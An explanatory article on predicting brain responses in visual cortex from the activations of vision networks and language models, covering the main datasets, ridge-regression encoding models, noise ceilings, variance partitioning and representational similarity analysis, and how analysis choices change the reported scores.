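# Predicting brain responses from vision networks and language models: what it shows about their representations, and where it fails

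## What is being compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

An encoding model is a fitted function that predicts a brain response from features of the stimulus. In vision research, these features now often come from an artificial neural network. Researchers give the network the same pictures that a person or a monkey has viewed, record its internal activations, and use regression to predict the recorded brain responses from them. They then test the predictions on pictures left out of the fit and treat their accuracy as evidence about what the network represents and how closely it resembles the brain. The method became established with networks for object recognition and has since spread to models that learn from captioned pictures and to language models that learn from text alone. Researchers disagree about how much it proves.

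### One photograph, two sets of numbers

*A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, by Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, introduces the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 different colour photographs, up to three times each, in as many as 40 sessions over a year. They lay in a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which has more than twice the field strength of an ordinary 3-tesla research machine, and kept their eyes on the centre of a screen. Each photograph, for example of a man eating pizza, appeared for three seconds, with a one-second gap before the next. The volunteers reported whether they had seen each photograph before at any point in the experiment. Functional MRI (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, here 1.8 mm on a side, and the team estimated the size of each voxel's response on every trial as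 a single number.

Allen and colleagues then ran the same photographs through AlexNet, a network trained to label the objects in photographs. For each voxel in the first few visual areas, they used part of the data to fit a weighted sum of AlexNet's internal values, then used it to predict the voxel's responses to the remaining photographs. They compared AlexNet with a bank of Gabor filters, which are simple detectors for edges of a given orientation and size, and with GNet, a network they trained from scratch on the brain responses. The Gabor filters accounted for a good deal of the variation in the responses, and AlexNet accounted for more. GNet predicted the responses about as well as AlexNet once it had enough data, and slightly better when it was trained on several people's scans at once.

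So a network developed without brain data, and with only its final weighting fitted to the scans, predicted these voxels about as well as one built to predict them. Results like this are why people take the comparison seriously. But the Gabor filters also predicted fairly well, which is a reason for some caution, since it shows that even a very simple model can predict a fair amount.

### Activations and layers

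A network of this sort applies a sequence of arithmetic steps to a picture, which it receives as a grid of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the values in a small patch of the grid by a set of weights, adds the products, and outputs zero if the sum falls below a threshold. That output is the unit's activation. Further operations pool the activations of neighbouring units and rescale them. The second layer takes the first layer's activations as its input, and so on up to the last layer. In a convolutional network such as AlexNet, the same weights apply at every position, so an edge detector in one corner of the picture has copies everywhere else.

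Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the last layer gives the right output, which for AlexNet is the name of an object. Nobody chooses what the units in between respond to. Their activations can all be read exactly, but they come without labels for what they represent, so one might want the brain as a reference point.

*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* represents the response of a brain element *v* to a language stimulus *S* as *f<sub>v</sub>*(*S*). Experiments never supply enough data to find *f<sub>v</sub>* among all possible functions, so researchers search only among functions of the form *g<sub>v</sub>*(*L*(*S*)), where *L* is the network's conversion of the stimulus into features and *g<sub>v</sub>* is a linear combination of those features. Because *g<sub>v</sub>* is so simple, researchers attribute a good prediction mostly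 to the features.

### What scanners and electrodes record

The brain data are much less complete than the model data. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by a few seconds, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. It is also coarse. *A modeling framework for determining modulation of neural-level tuning* estimates that one voxel's response reflects hundreds of thousands of neurons.

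The signal also isn't a simple measure of how often those neurons fire. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reviews experiments that combined fMRI with electrical recording in the visual system of monkeys. The blood signal followed the input to a region and the processing within it more closely than the region's output, and in some cases it stayed strong where the neurons had stopped firing. According to Logothetis, fMRI also cannot easily separate signals arriving from the eyes from signals fed back by other brain areas, and it may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. The NSD volunteers were doing a memory task, and in several of them Allen and colleagues found that activity across nearly the whole cortex differed between photographs correctly recognised as old and those correctly judged new, a difference that a network given only the current photograph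 has no information about.

Electrodes record closer to the neurons and pick up their spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. If one cell's spikes stand out clearly, the recording is called single-unit activity. Otherwise it is called multi-unit activity, the summed spikes of a small population of neurons, which Logothetis places within 100 to 300 micrometres of the electrode's tip. Most electrode recordings used in these comparisons come from macaques, whose visual system has areas corresponding to the human ones.

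Much of the data treated as single-neuron recordings in this literature is multi-unit activity. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) describe 168 neurons in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, but a figure caption in the same paper describes multi-unit sites. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports multi-unit responses with the same totals, 168 sites in IT and 128 in the neighbouring area V4, from two monkeys whose weights also match. The public dataset used in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* also consists of 168 multi-unit recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques.

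Some datasets contain recordings from single neurons. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports 458 isolated neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 255 in V4. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) tests networks against both single-neuron recordings and recordings that combine neighbouring neurons, and labels each type. The distinction matters because neighbouring neurons can have different preferences, so a model may predict their sum well and still be wrong about each of them.

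### Early and high-level visual cortex

Visual information passes through a series of areas, and the result of comparing a network with the brain depends on which area one records from. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular places and orientations, and Gabor filters describe them well. The pattern of activity in V1 changes when an object moves or turns. High-level visual cortex, at the far end of the pathway, is IT cortex in macaques and occipitotemporal cortex in humans. A simple classifier can use the activity there to tell a car from a face across large changes of position, size and viewpoint. V4 falls in between. Lindsey and Issa point out that neurons in high-level cortex also carry information beyond the object's identity, such as its pose.

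The NSD scans show the change along the pathway in humans. Allen and colleagues arranged photographs by the similarity of the brain activity they evoked. In one volunteer, activity in a part of high-level cortex produced a progression from people through animals to inanimate objects, while activity in the first three visual areas produced no such progression. The photographs formed tighter groups further forward in the brain, including one of mostly round foods. Allen and colleagues warn against calling such a group semantic, because visual features that typically go with a category could produce the same grouping.

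### Three kinds of network

A vision-only network receives pixels as input. Some learn from category labels, as AlexNet did. Others learn from images without labels, for instance by being trained to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same picture. This difference matters for claims that vision alone is enough to produce brain-like features, because labels already reflect human decisions about which pictures belong together.

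Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one part for images and one for text, and training makes their activations more similar for a picture and its caption and less similar for mismatched pairs. To predict brain responses to a photograph, researchers can use the image part alone. It then takes the same input as a vision-only network, and language affects its activations only through training.

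Text-only language models can't take pictures as input, so researchers give them descriptions instead. NSD is convenient for this because its photographs come from COCO, a computer-vision collection for which people had already written captions. If a volunteer views a photograph of a man eating pizza, the model gets a sentence describing that scene. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* reports this kind of comparison between large language models and the NSD scans.

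### The main datasets

A handful of datasets supply most of the brain responses:

- NSD, described above, covers 70,566 distinct photographs across its eight volunteers.
- THINGS is a database of object photographs for which Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected brain and behavioural data. The fMRI part has three people, with 8,640 images for fitting and 100 repeated images for testing, according to *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*.
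- BOLD Moments, from Lahner, Dwivedi and colleagues, in *BOLD Moments*, has fMRI responses to short videos instead of still pictures.
- The THINGS ventral stream spiking dataset has recordings from V1, V4 and IT of two macaques. Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, give more than 25,000 images, while the data repository, NIN's *TVSD* (2024), lists about 22,000. The signal is multi-unit activity from 15 electrode arrays, as *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* specifies.
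- Triple-N brings the NSD approach to macaques. Bao (2026), in *Triple-N dataset*, describes recordings with Neuropixels, dense probes that can isolate hundreds of units at once, while the animals viewed 1,000 of the NSD photographs. The preprint, *Triple-N Dataset*, gives a total of five macaques and over 30,000 units.
- The Pereira sentences, which Francisco Pereira and colleagues published in 2018, are several hundred sentences with fMRI responses from people who read them. They serve for work on language, where there is no picture at all.

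The human datasets contain a lot of data from each of a few people. This suits a method that fits a separate function for every voxel in every person, but three or eight volunteers are too few to show much about how much people vary.

### Where the method came from

Encoding models are older than the networks. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* traces their history to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed that neurons in V1 have receptive fields tuned to particular features of an image. The standard analysis of fMRI instead compared conditions voxel by voxel, which shows where in the brain a difference arises but reveals less about what the region is doing. With voxelwise encoding models, researchers could study which features of the stimulus raise or lower a voxel's response, as Hubel and Wiesel had done for neurons.

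Researchers first wrote the features by hand and later took them from trained networks, a change that *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* describes. Hand-written features worked for V1, but nobody knew which features to write for V4 and IT, and models of those areas had limited success. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues optimised a network to recognise objects and let the optimisation determine the features. The network's top layer predicted responses in macaque IT much better than earlier models had, and a middle layer predicted V4 responses best.

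### From prediction to shared computation

Four claims follow one another in this work, often within a paragraph:

1. The network predicts the region. Some weighting of its activations tracks the region's responses to new pictures.
2. The network therefore holds information that varies with the region's responses.
3. The network and the region may represent the same features.
4. They may compute in a similar way.

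Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Accurate predictions for pictures left out of the fit show that the network can predict the region's responses, at least for pictures of that type. It follows almost directly that the network holds related information, because otherwise a weighted sum of its activations could not rise and fall with the voxel's response. But the predictions don't show what that information is about.

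Suppose a voxel responds to food, and a unit in a network responds to round shapes in warm colours. Across photographs full of pizzas and oranges, their responses will rise and fall together, so the unit will predict the voxel. To conclude that both represent the same feature, a researcher needs pictures that contain one feature without the other, such as a beach ball or a plate of spinach.

It is also hard to establish that a pattern of brain activity represents something. *Decoding the Brain* argues against the decoder's dictum, the assumption that decoding information from a pattern is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Successful decoding shows only that the information is latent in the activity. Encoding models, which predict brain activity from the stimulus, have the same limitation. *Representational models* notes that calling a pattern a representation is an interpretation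 of its function. A correlation with the stimulus does not establish how the rest of the brain uses the pattern. Similarly, a regression may draw on network activations that make no difference to the network's output.

Similar computation is the hardest of the four to establish, because different procedures can produce the same features. Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical observer that is given the correct category of every object. It predicted IT responses above chance, though less well than their network, even though it computes nothing from an image. A language model given a caption may have other things in common with visual cortex, but it cannot share the steps that lead from light on the retina to a recognised object, because a person carried out those steps before writing the caption.

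Yamins and colleagues found that the order of the network's layers matched the order of the cortical areas, although they had fitted none of the layers to brain data. They took this to suggest that pressure to recognise objects had directly shaped the neural mechanisms. The matching order supports a shared computation better than one good score in IT would. But the evidence still consists of prediction scores, one for each layer and area, and a network that built up similar features by other operations could in principle produce the same pattern.

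## How are brain responses predicted from a network's activations?

Researchers compute a brain score in several steps, and they have a choice to make at most of them. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues used a fairly typical version of this procedure to predict how human and macaque visual cortex responded to the same 1,000 photographs, so their study is a good running example.

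### Measuring the responses

The photographs came from the set that NSD volunteers have in common. Conwell and colleagues used data from the four volunteers who had seen every photograph three times, and averaged each voxel's three responses to each photograph. They also showed the photographs to six macaques for 150 milliseconds at a time and recorded multi-unit activity, which they averaged over a median of 19 to 40 viewings per photograph. Each voxel or electrode therefore has 1,000 average responses, one per photograph. They used 500 photographs to fit the encoding models and the other 500 to test them.

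Each voxel's response to a photograph is an estimate, because the slow blood response to one NSD photograph overlapped with the response to the next. To separate them, Allen and colleagues fitted a response curve for each trial, choosing the best of 20 curve shapes for each voxel. They also estimated noise from voxels that the photographs did not drive, and stabilised the result with ridge regression. These refinements made the responses much more repeatable than a simpler analysis of the same scans did, so a change in how the scans are analysed can raise a network's score even if the network stays the same.

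Films and stories have no separate trials, so researchers usually enter each feature into the regression several times at different delays and fit a separate weight for each delay, as *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes. Delays of two, four, six and eight seconds are common.

### From a layer to a manageable set of features

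Next, the researchers run each photograph through the network and record the activations of one layer. An early convolutional layer can produce hundreds of thousands of activations per photograph, many more than the number of photographs, so most researchers reduce the number of activations before using them to predict brain responses.

Principal component analysis is one way to reduce the number of features used for prediction. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most across the training pictures, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The researcher keeps the first few hundred of these directions, called components. With 500 training pictures, there can be at most 499. A direction with little variance gets dropped even if it is the one that predicts the brain responses.

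Conwell and colleagues used sparse random projection instead. Each new feature adds up a random selection of the original activations, and the selection doesn't depend on the data at all. This works because of a mathematical result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It gives the number of random features that will preserve the distances between all the pictures to within a chosen tolerance. The number depends on how many pictures there are and not on how many activations each one has. For *n* pictures and a tolerance ε (on squared distances), it is

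4 ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

With 1,000 pictures and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 5,920, which Conwell and colleagues used for every layer of every network.

Other studies reduce the activations much further. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2026) projected all its features to 256 dimensions. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) averaged the activations within each cell of a grid laid over the picture. A grid of one cell leaves 32 features and discards all information about position. An eight-by-eight grid leaves 2,048 features and keeps coarse position, which one would expect to matter for an area like V1.

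### Ridge regression

The features form a table *X* with *n* rows, one per training picture, and *p* columns, one per feature. The responses of one voxel form a column *y* of *n* numbers. The regression fits a list *b* of *p* weights so that the weighted sums *Xb* are close to *y*. Ordinary least squares uses the weights with the smallest total squared error. With 5,920 features and 500 pictures, this method fails because infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them predict responses to new pictures badly.

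Ridge regression adds a cost for large weights. As Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, set it out, the weights are those that minimise

‖*y* − *Xb*‖² + λ‖*b*‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squares of the entries. The left-hand term is thus the squared error over the training pictures, and the right-hand term is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, a positive number known as the penalty. The solution has a closed form:

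*b* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

Here *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. If each feature has a mean of zero, the entries of *X*ᵀ*X* measure how strongly each pair of features varies together.

Ridge regression shrinks the weights by different amounts along the independent directions in which the features vary. Each direction has an eigenvalue σ, which is large if the features vary a lot along it, and ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight in that direction by σ/(σ + λ). If λ is 1, a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps 1%. The fit therefore relies on the directions in which the features vary most and mostly leaves out the ones where noise would dominate. Because σ depends on the scale of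 the features, many researchers standardise them first.

Everything in the solution except *y* is the same for all voxels that share a penalty, so a computer can do the slow matrix inversion once and reuse the result for a hundred thousand voxels. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give this as a reason for the method's popularity. When there are more features than pictures, an equivalent formula inverts an *n* by *n* matrix instead, which here is 500 by 500.

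Researchers mostly avoid regressions more powerful than a weighted sum, so that they can attribute a good prediction to the features rather than to the regression. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give the example of pixels, which contain all the information about what a picture shows, so a sufficiently flexible function could predict a category-selective voxel from pixels alone. But with thousands of features, even a weighted sum is quite flexible.

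### Choosing the penalty and the layer

If λ is too small, the model fits noise in the training data, and if it is too large, the model underuses helpful features. Researchers usually try a range of values that spans many powers of ten. For each value, they fit the model on part of the training data and predict the rest, repeating this with a different part held out each time. They keep the value that predicts best on average, refit the model on all the training data with it, and only then use the test pictures.

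Researchers disagree somewhat about how to choose the best penalty. Conwell and colleagues chose the one that gave the highest correlation between predicted and actual responses, since correlation was also their final score. Leutenegger chose the one with the smallest squared error. The penalty mainly shrinks the predictions, and a correlation doesn't change when all the predictions shrink by the same factor, so it gives only weak guidance. In Leutenegger's simulations, choosing by correlation often selected the smallest penalty available, even for reliable voxels, while choosing by squared error never did.

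The layer should also be chosen using the training data. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with fMRI responses to short videos. For each brain region, they picked the layer that scored best on the 1,000 training videos, averaged over ten people, and then reported that layer's score on 102 other videos. A common alternative is to score every layer and report the maximum, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) does. If the same data are used to pick the layer and to score it, the maximum will be somewhat too high, because it is partly due to luck. A network with 48 layers also has more chances to get a high score by luck than one with 12.

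It is also risky to conclude much from which layer predicts a voxel best. Neighbouring layers have strongly correlated activations and often predict a voxel almost equally well, so a little noise can change which layer predicts best. Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest fitting all the layers together and averaging the layer numbers, weighting each by how much that layer contributes to the prediction.

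Randomly splitting a continuous recording into training and test data can inflate the score, because neighbouring moments in a scan resemble each other whatever the stimulus. Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead hold out whole runs (unbroken stretches of scanning), and *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) holds out whole sessions.

### Scoring the predictions

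Most researchers score the held-out predictions with Pearson's correlation *r* or with explained variance, *R*². If *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* the mean response,

*R*² = 1 − ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² / ‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²

A perfect prediction scores 1 on both *r* and *R*², but *R*² also penalises predictions of the wrong size. Suppose a model predicts that each response will depart from the mean by half as much as it does. Its *r* is 1 and its *R*² is 0.75. If it predicts departures three times too large, *r* is still 1 but *R*² is −3. A negative *R*² means that the model did worse than always guessing the mean.

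A useless model's expected score can differ from zero. Leutenegger predicted each held-out group of responses with the mean of the remaining responses, which contains no information about the pictures, and got an average correlation of −0.092. The correlation was negative because the mean of the remaining responses is slightly lower when the held-out responses are strong and slightly higher when they are weak. Researchers therefore often shuffle the predictions many times to estimate the score that chance alone would produce.

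### The noise ceiling

A voxel's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next, and no model that sees only the photograph can predict that variation. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score given this limit. Allen and colleagues assume that each response is the sum of a signal, which depends only on the photograph, and random noise with a mean of zero. Write σ<sub>s</sub> for the standard deviation of the signal across photographs and σ<sub>n</sub> for that of the noise. Averaging *n* showings leaves the signal alone and divides the variance of the noise by *n*, so the share of variance that a perfect model could explain is

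σ<sub>s</sub>² / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>n</sub>²/*n*)

Dividing top and bottom by σ<sub>n</sub>² gives the formula in the NSD paper, where it appears as a percentage:

noise ceiling = ncsnr² / (ncsnr² + 1/*n*)

The noise ceiling signal-to-noise ratio (ncsnr) is σ<sub>s</sub>/σ<sub>n</sub>, the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise. To estimate it, Allen and colleagues rescaled each voxel's responses within every scan session to a variance of 1. They then computed the variance across the three showings of each photograph and averaged it over photographs to get σ<sub>n</sub>². They set σ<sub>s</sub>² to 1 − σ<sub>n</sub>², or to zero if that was negative.

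For a voxel with an ncsnr of 0.2 and three showings per photograph, the ceiling is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.333), or about 0.107. A perfect model would therefore explain about 11% of the variance in the averaged responses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, the square root of the ceiling. With single showings the ceiling would fall to 4%, and with 30 showings it would rise to 55%. The ceiling for a typical voxel in the visual cortex of the NSD volunteers is much higher, at 36% of the variance, or a correlation of 0.60.

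It is easy to forget to take the square root when calculating the highest correlation a model could reach. If two sets of responses to the same photographs correlate at 0.36, a perfect model could explain 36% of the variance in either set, so its correlation with either set could be at most 0.60, the square root of 0.36. A model that reaches a correlation of 0.30 has half the maximum correlation and explains a quarter of the explainable variance. Someone who mistook 0.36 for the maximum correlation would report that the model reached 83% of it. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, list this mistake among the known errors in the field.

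Maier and colleagues also examined how accurately four common estimators measure the ceiling. They derived formulas for the estimators and checked them on simulated data, where the true ceiling is known. One estimator, the NSD approach, relies on the variance across showings. Another splits the showings into two halves, correlates the half-averages, and corrects for each half having fewer showings than the whole. Both are accurate if the brain's underlying response to a picture is the same every time. If the response changes between showings, both underestimate the ceiling by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of showings. This could be a problem for NSD, which showed each photograph three times during a memory task, because a volunteer's brain may respond differently to a photograph they remember.

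The estimate can also be too high. Noise shared between trials, such as a slow drift in the scanner, can be mistaken for signal. Setting negative variances to zero also inflates the estimate for weakly responding voxels and small sets of stimuli, because it raises the values that fall below zero by chance but leaves those that are too high unchanged.

The ceiling is harder to estimate when the repeats come from different people who each saw a film or heard a story once. One method predicts each person's responses from the others' responses and extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues show that this method tends to underestimate the ceiling, which may be why researchers often report models that score above it. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend giving an interval for the normalized score. For a raw correlation of 0.30 and a ceiling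 of at least 0.60, the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.50. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, note that these ceilings account only for noise in the brain data, not for the reliability of the networks.

### Predicting from two sets of features at once

Much of the debate about language and vision depends on comparing sets of features. Fitting each set separately and declaring a winner ignores the possibility that a voxel reflects both, so researchers also fit joint models. A single penalty suits these poorly, since a set of thousands of visual features may need a very different λ from a set of a few hundred language features. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own. With *V* for vision and *L* for language, it minimises

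‖*y* − *X<sub>V</sub>b<sub>V</sub>* − *X<sub>L</sub>b<sub>L</sub>*‖² + λ<sub>V</sub>‖*b<sub>V</sub>*‖² + λ<sub>L</sub>‖*b<sub>L</sub>*‖²

Nadolskis and colleagues did this for two NSD volunteers, choosing both penalties for each voxel by cross-validation within the training data. If the language features don't help predict a voxel, cross-validation will tend to select a very large λ<sub>L</sub>, which shrinks the language weights almost to zero and makes that voxel's model effectively a vision model.

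Banded ridge regression can prevent researchers from misinterpreting what a brain area represents. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an experiment with films in which labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in early visual areas. Objects and actions come with characteristic patterns of motion, so the labels could predict this activity even if those areas don't represent meaning. When the researchers added motion features in a banded model, the labels no longer contributed to the predictions in early areas but still did in higher ones. In another film dataset with 22 sets of features, ordinary ridge regression spread its predictions over the equivalent of roughly 2 to 10 sets per voxel, while banded ridge used about 1 to 4 and predicted the responses better. Banded ridge can't choose between two identical sets, though, and how it splits the prediction between them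 may depend on details of the fitting.

Variance partitioning extends the comparison by dividing up the explained variance. For example, vision features might explain 0.30 of a voxel's variance, language features 0.25, and the joint model 0.35.

- Vision alone accounts for 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, since that is what the joint model loses without it.
- Language alone accounts for 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05.
- The two share 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.20.

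So most of what the language features predict here, the vision features predict as well. The shared 0.20 can't be assigned to either set, and the calculation can't show which set is closer to what the voxel responds to. The unique parts can also depend on the choice of features. Nadolskis and colleagues found that a contrast in what vision adds can change sign when only the text features change.

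All three scores are estimates from noisy test data, so they can imply a negative amount of variance, which is impossible. For example, if adding language makes the joint model overfit and its score drops to 0.28, the unique part for language comes out at −0.02.

Each extra set of features roughly doubles the work. Conwell and colleagues partitioned the variance in human visual cortex between vision features, language features and the recordings from macaques, which took seven regressions. For *m* sets the number is 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1, so 22 sets would need more than four million. For such cases Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose the product measure, which needs only one joint model. Each set *j* gets credit for

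Σ *ŷ<sub>j</sub>*(2*y* − *ŷ*) / Σ *y*²

where *ŷ* is the whole prediction, *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* is the part of it that comes from set *j*, and *y* has a mean of zero. The credits add up to the *R*² of the joint model. The price is that they no longer separate unique variance from shared variance.

### Representational similarity analysis and decoding

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain region without fitting any weights. For every pair of pictures, the researcher measures how different the region's two response patterns are, often as 1 minus their correlation across voxels. These differences form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher computes a matrix of the same form from the network's activations, and the score is the correlation between the two matrices. If a region responds similarly to a pizza and an orange but quite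 differently to a car, a network that does the same will score well. According to *Representational geometry*, the method's main attraction is that nobody has to work out which voxel corresponds to which unit.

RSA is also stricter in one respect because it fits no weights. Suppose a tenth of a layer's units respond to object category and the rest to texture, while the brain region responds only to category. Ridge regression can give the category units large weights and predict the region well. RSA uses every unit as it is, so texture would dominate the network's matrix and the score would be low. Höfling and colleagues saw a difference of this kind in their video data. The best networks predicted most regions at least as well as other people's brains did when ridge regression was used, but the networks showed no similar sign of having reached that level with RSA.

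*Representational models* shows that the two methods still evaluate the same summary of the data, the second moment of the activity profiles. This second moment also determines how well a researcher could decode any given feature from the region.

RSA has its own noise ceiling, usually based on how much people differ. According to *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024), comparing each person's matrix with the group average gives an upper bound, which is too high because the average includes that person. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower bound.

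Decoding reverses the direction of encoding by using the activity of many voxels to predict something about the stimulus, such as whether a photograph contained food. A decoder assigns weights to voxels, whereas an encoding model assigns them to features. A decoder can predict the presence of food very accurately by combining many voxels that each carry a little information about it, even if nearly all of their activity relates to something else. An encoding model of the same voxels would show that food explains very little of their responses. Encoding is therefore better suited to measuring how fully a set of features explains a region's responses.

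### Choices that change the score

How the researcher treats repeats and ceilings can change the reported number several times over. Take a typical NSD voxel, with a ceiling of 36% for the average of three showings, and a model that captures exactly half of the variance in its signal. The same predictions could appear in a paper as any of these:

| What the score is based on | Explained variance | Correlation |
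|---|---|---|
| Single showings | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Average of three showings | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Average of three showings, divided by the ceiling | 0.50 | 0.71 |

This makes raw scores hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of repeats. In the study by Conwell and colleagues, the macaque responses were averaged over many more viewings than the human ones, so we can't attribute a higher raw correlation in the monkeys to the model alone.

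Dividing by the ceiling helps, but the result is unstable for voxels that hardly respond. If a voxel's ceiling is 2% and a model explains 1% by luck, the normalised score is 50%. Researchers therefore drop unreliable voxels, but their thresholds differ. Conwell and colleagues and Nadolskis and colleagues required an ncsnr of at least about 0.2. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* requires a ceiling above 5% for single showings, or an ncsnr of about 0.23. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* uses 0.6 for most analyses and no threshold for encoding models. A strict threshold raises a region's average raw score, but the score then describes only the region's most reliable voxels. Nadolskis and colleagues repeated their analysis at 0.3 and 0.4 and found stable results. Leutenegger measured reliability on a separate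 set of pictures, so that voxel selection could not favour any model on the pictures used for scoring.

The way researchers rescale the responses can also matter. Allen and colleagues suggest rescaling within each scan session, while *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* does it within each run. Leutenegger shows that rescaling can reverse a ranking of networks. An earlier analysis of THINGS data had found that a network with random, untrained weights matched V1 better than a trained one, by 0.030 on an RSA score. All the pictures in that analysis came from a single session, but the responses had been rescaled across all sessions together, which left an average pattern specific to that session in the data. Removing that pattern reduced the advantage to 0.005. In NSD, the untrained network had no advantage after the standard rescaling, but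 it led by 0.116 when Leutenegger used the unscaled responses, and it led in all eight volunteers. With ridge regression, the trained network did better in both datasets.

The leftover pattern makes the brain's dissimilarity matrix reflect mostly how strongly each picture drives V1 overall, which depends on contrast. The untrained network's matrix has this property more strongly than the trained network's.

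*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in electrical recordings from people who viewed city scenes in two blocks. A matrix that recorded only which block each scene belonged to reached 78% of the noise ceiling before a correction for the blocks, and about zero after it. The study then varied the dissimilarity measure, the time window, the participants and the electrodes. The order of the models changed across these variants, so the study doesn't interpret it. But the best model fell short of the ceiling in every variant, reaching between 15% and 51% of its lower bound.

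## What have brain responses revealed about vision-only networks?

Networks that recognise objects well tend to predict responses in high-level visual cortex well. Researchers found this in 2014 and have since tried to explain it by varying a network's training, architecture, objective, training images and size, one at a time where possible.

### The link between recognition and prediction

Yamins and colleagues showed macaques 5,760 images of realistic 3D objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied widely in position, size and orientation. Each appeared on a randomly chosen natural background, so the background gave no clue to what the object was.

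The team then ran the same images through nearly 6,000 small networks with one to three layers. Each network had 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the patch each unit responded to. The filter weights were random, within ranges fixed by the settings, so the study compared the networks' designs more than what they had learned. For each network, the team trained a classifier on the output to measure recognition accuracy and fitted a regression to measure how well the output predicted IT responses.

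Networks that recognized objects more accurately also tended to predict responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better. The correlation between recognition accuracy and IT prediction was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with random settings and 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search that selected for accuracy. The best networks from that search predicted IT responses as well as the best from a separate search that selected directly for IT prediction.

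Yamins and colleagues then built the larger, four-layer network whose layers follow the order of the cortical areas. At the median recording site, the layers explained these shares of the explainable variance:

| Area | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 8% | 48% | 52% | 33% |
| IT | 4% | 21% | 36% | 48% |

The best of the earlier models they tested explained 34% in V4 and 26% in IT. Layer 2 predicts V4 almost as well as layer 3 does, so the layers match brain areas only loosely. In a harder test for IT, the team fitted the regression on half of the categories, and the network still predicted how IT arranged images from the other half.

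### Training

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) examined how much learning adds to networks with random filters by comparing trained and untrained copies of nine architectures with 8 to 201 layers. The trained copies had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. The brain data were fMRI responses from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places.

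Storrs and colleagues used a form of RSA that allows some fitting. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components, computed a dissimilarity matrix for each component, and weighted these matrices to match the matrix from high-level cortex. They also ran a version without this reweighting of features, in which they weighted only whole layers. In both cases they tested the result on people and pictures left out of the fit. The average shares of explainable variance were:

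| | Features as they are | Features reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | about 0.20 | 0.48 |

Training and reweighting each add less than 0.1 alone, but together they add 0.36. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet produces features relevant to high-level cortex, but not in the proportions found there. After reweighting, the best match to V1 came about halfway through a network and the best match to high-level cortex about 70% of the way through. This difference did not appear without reweighting.

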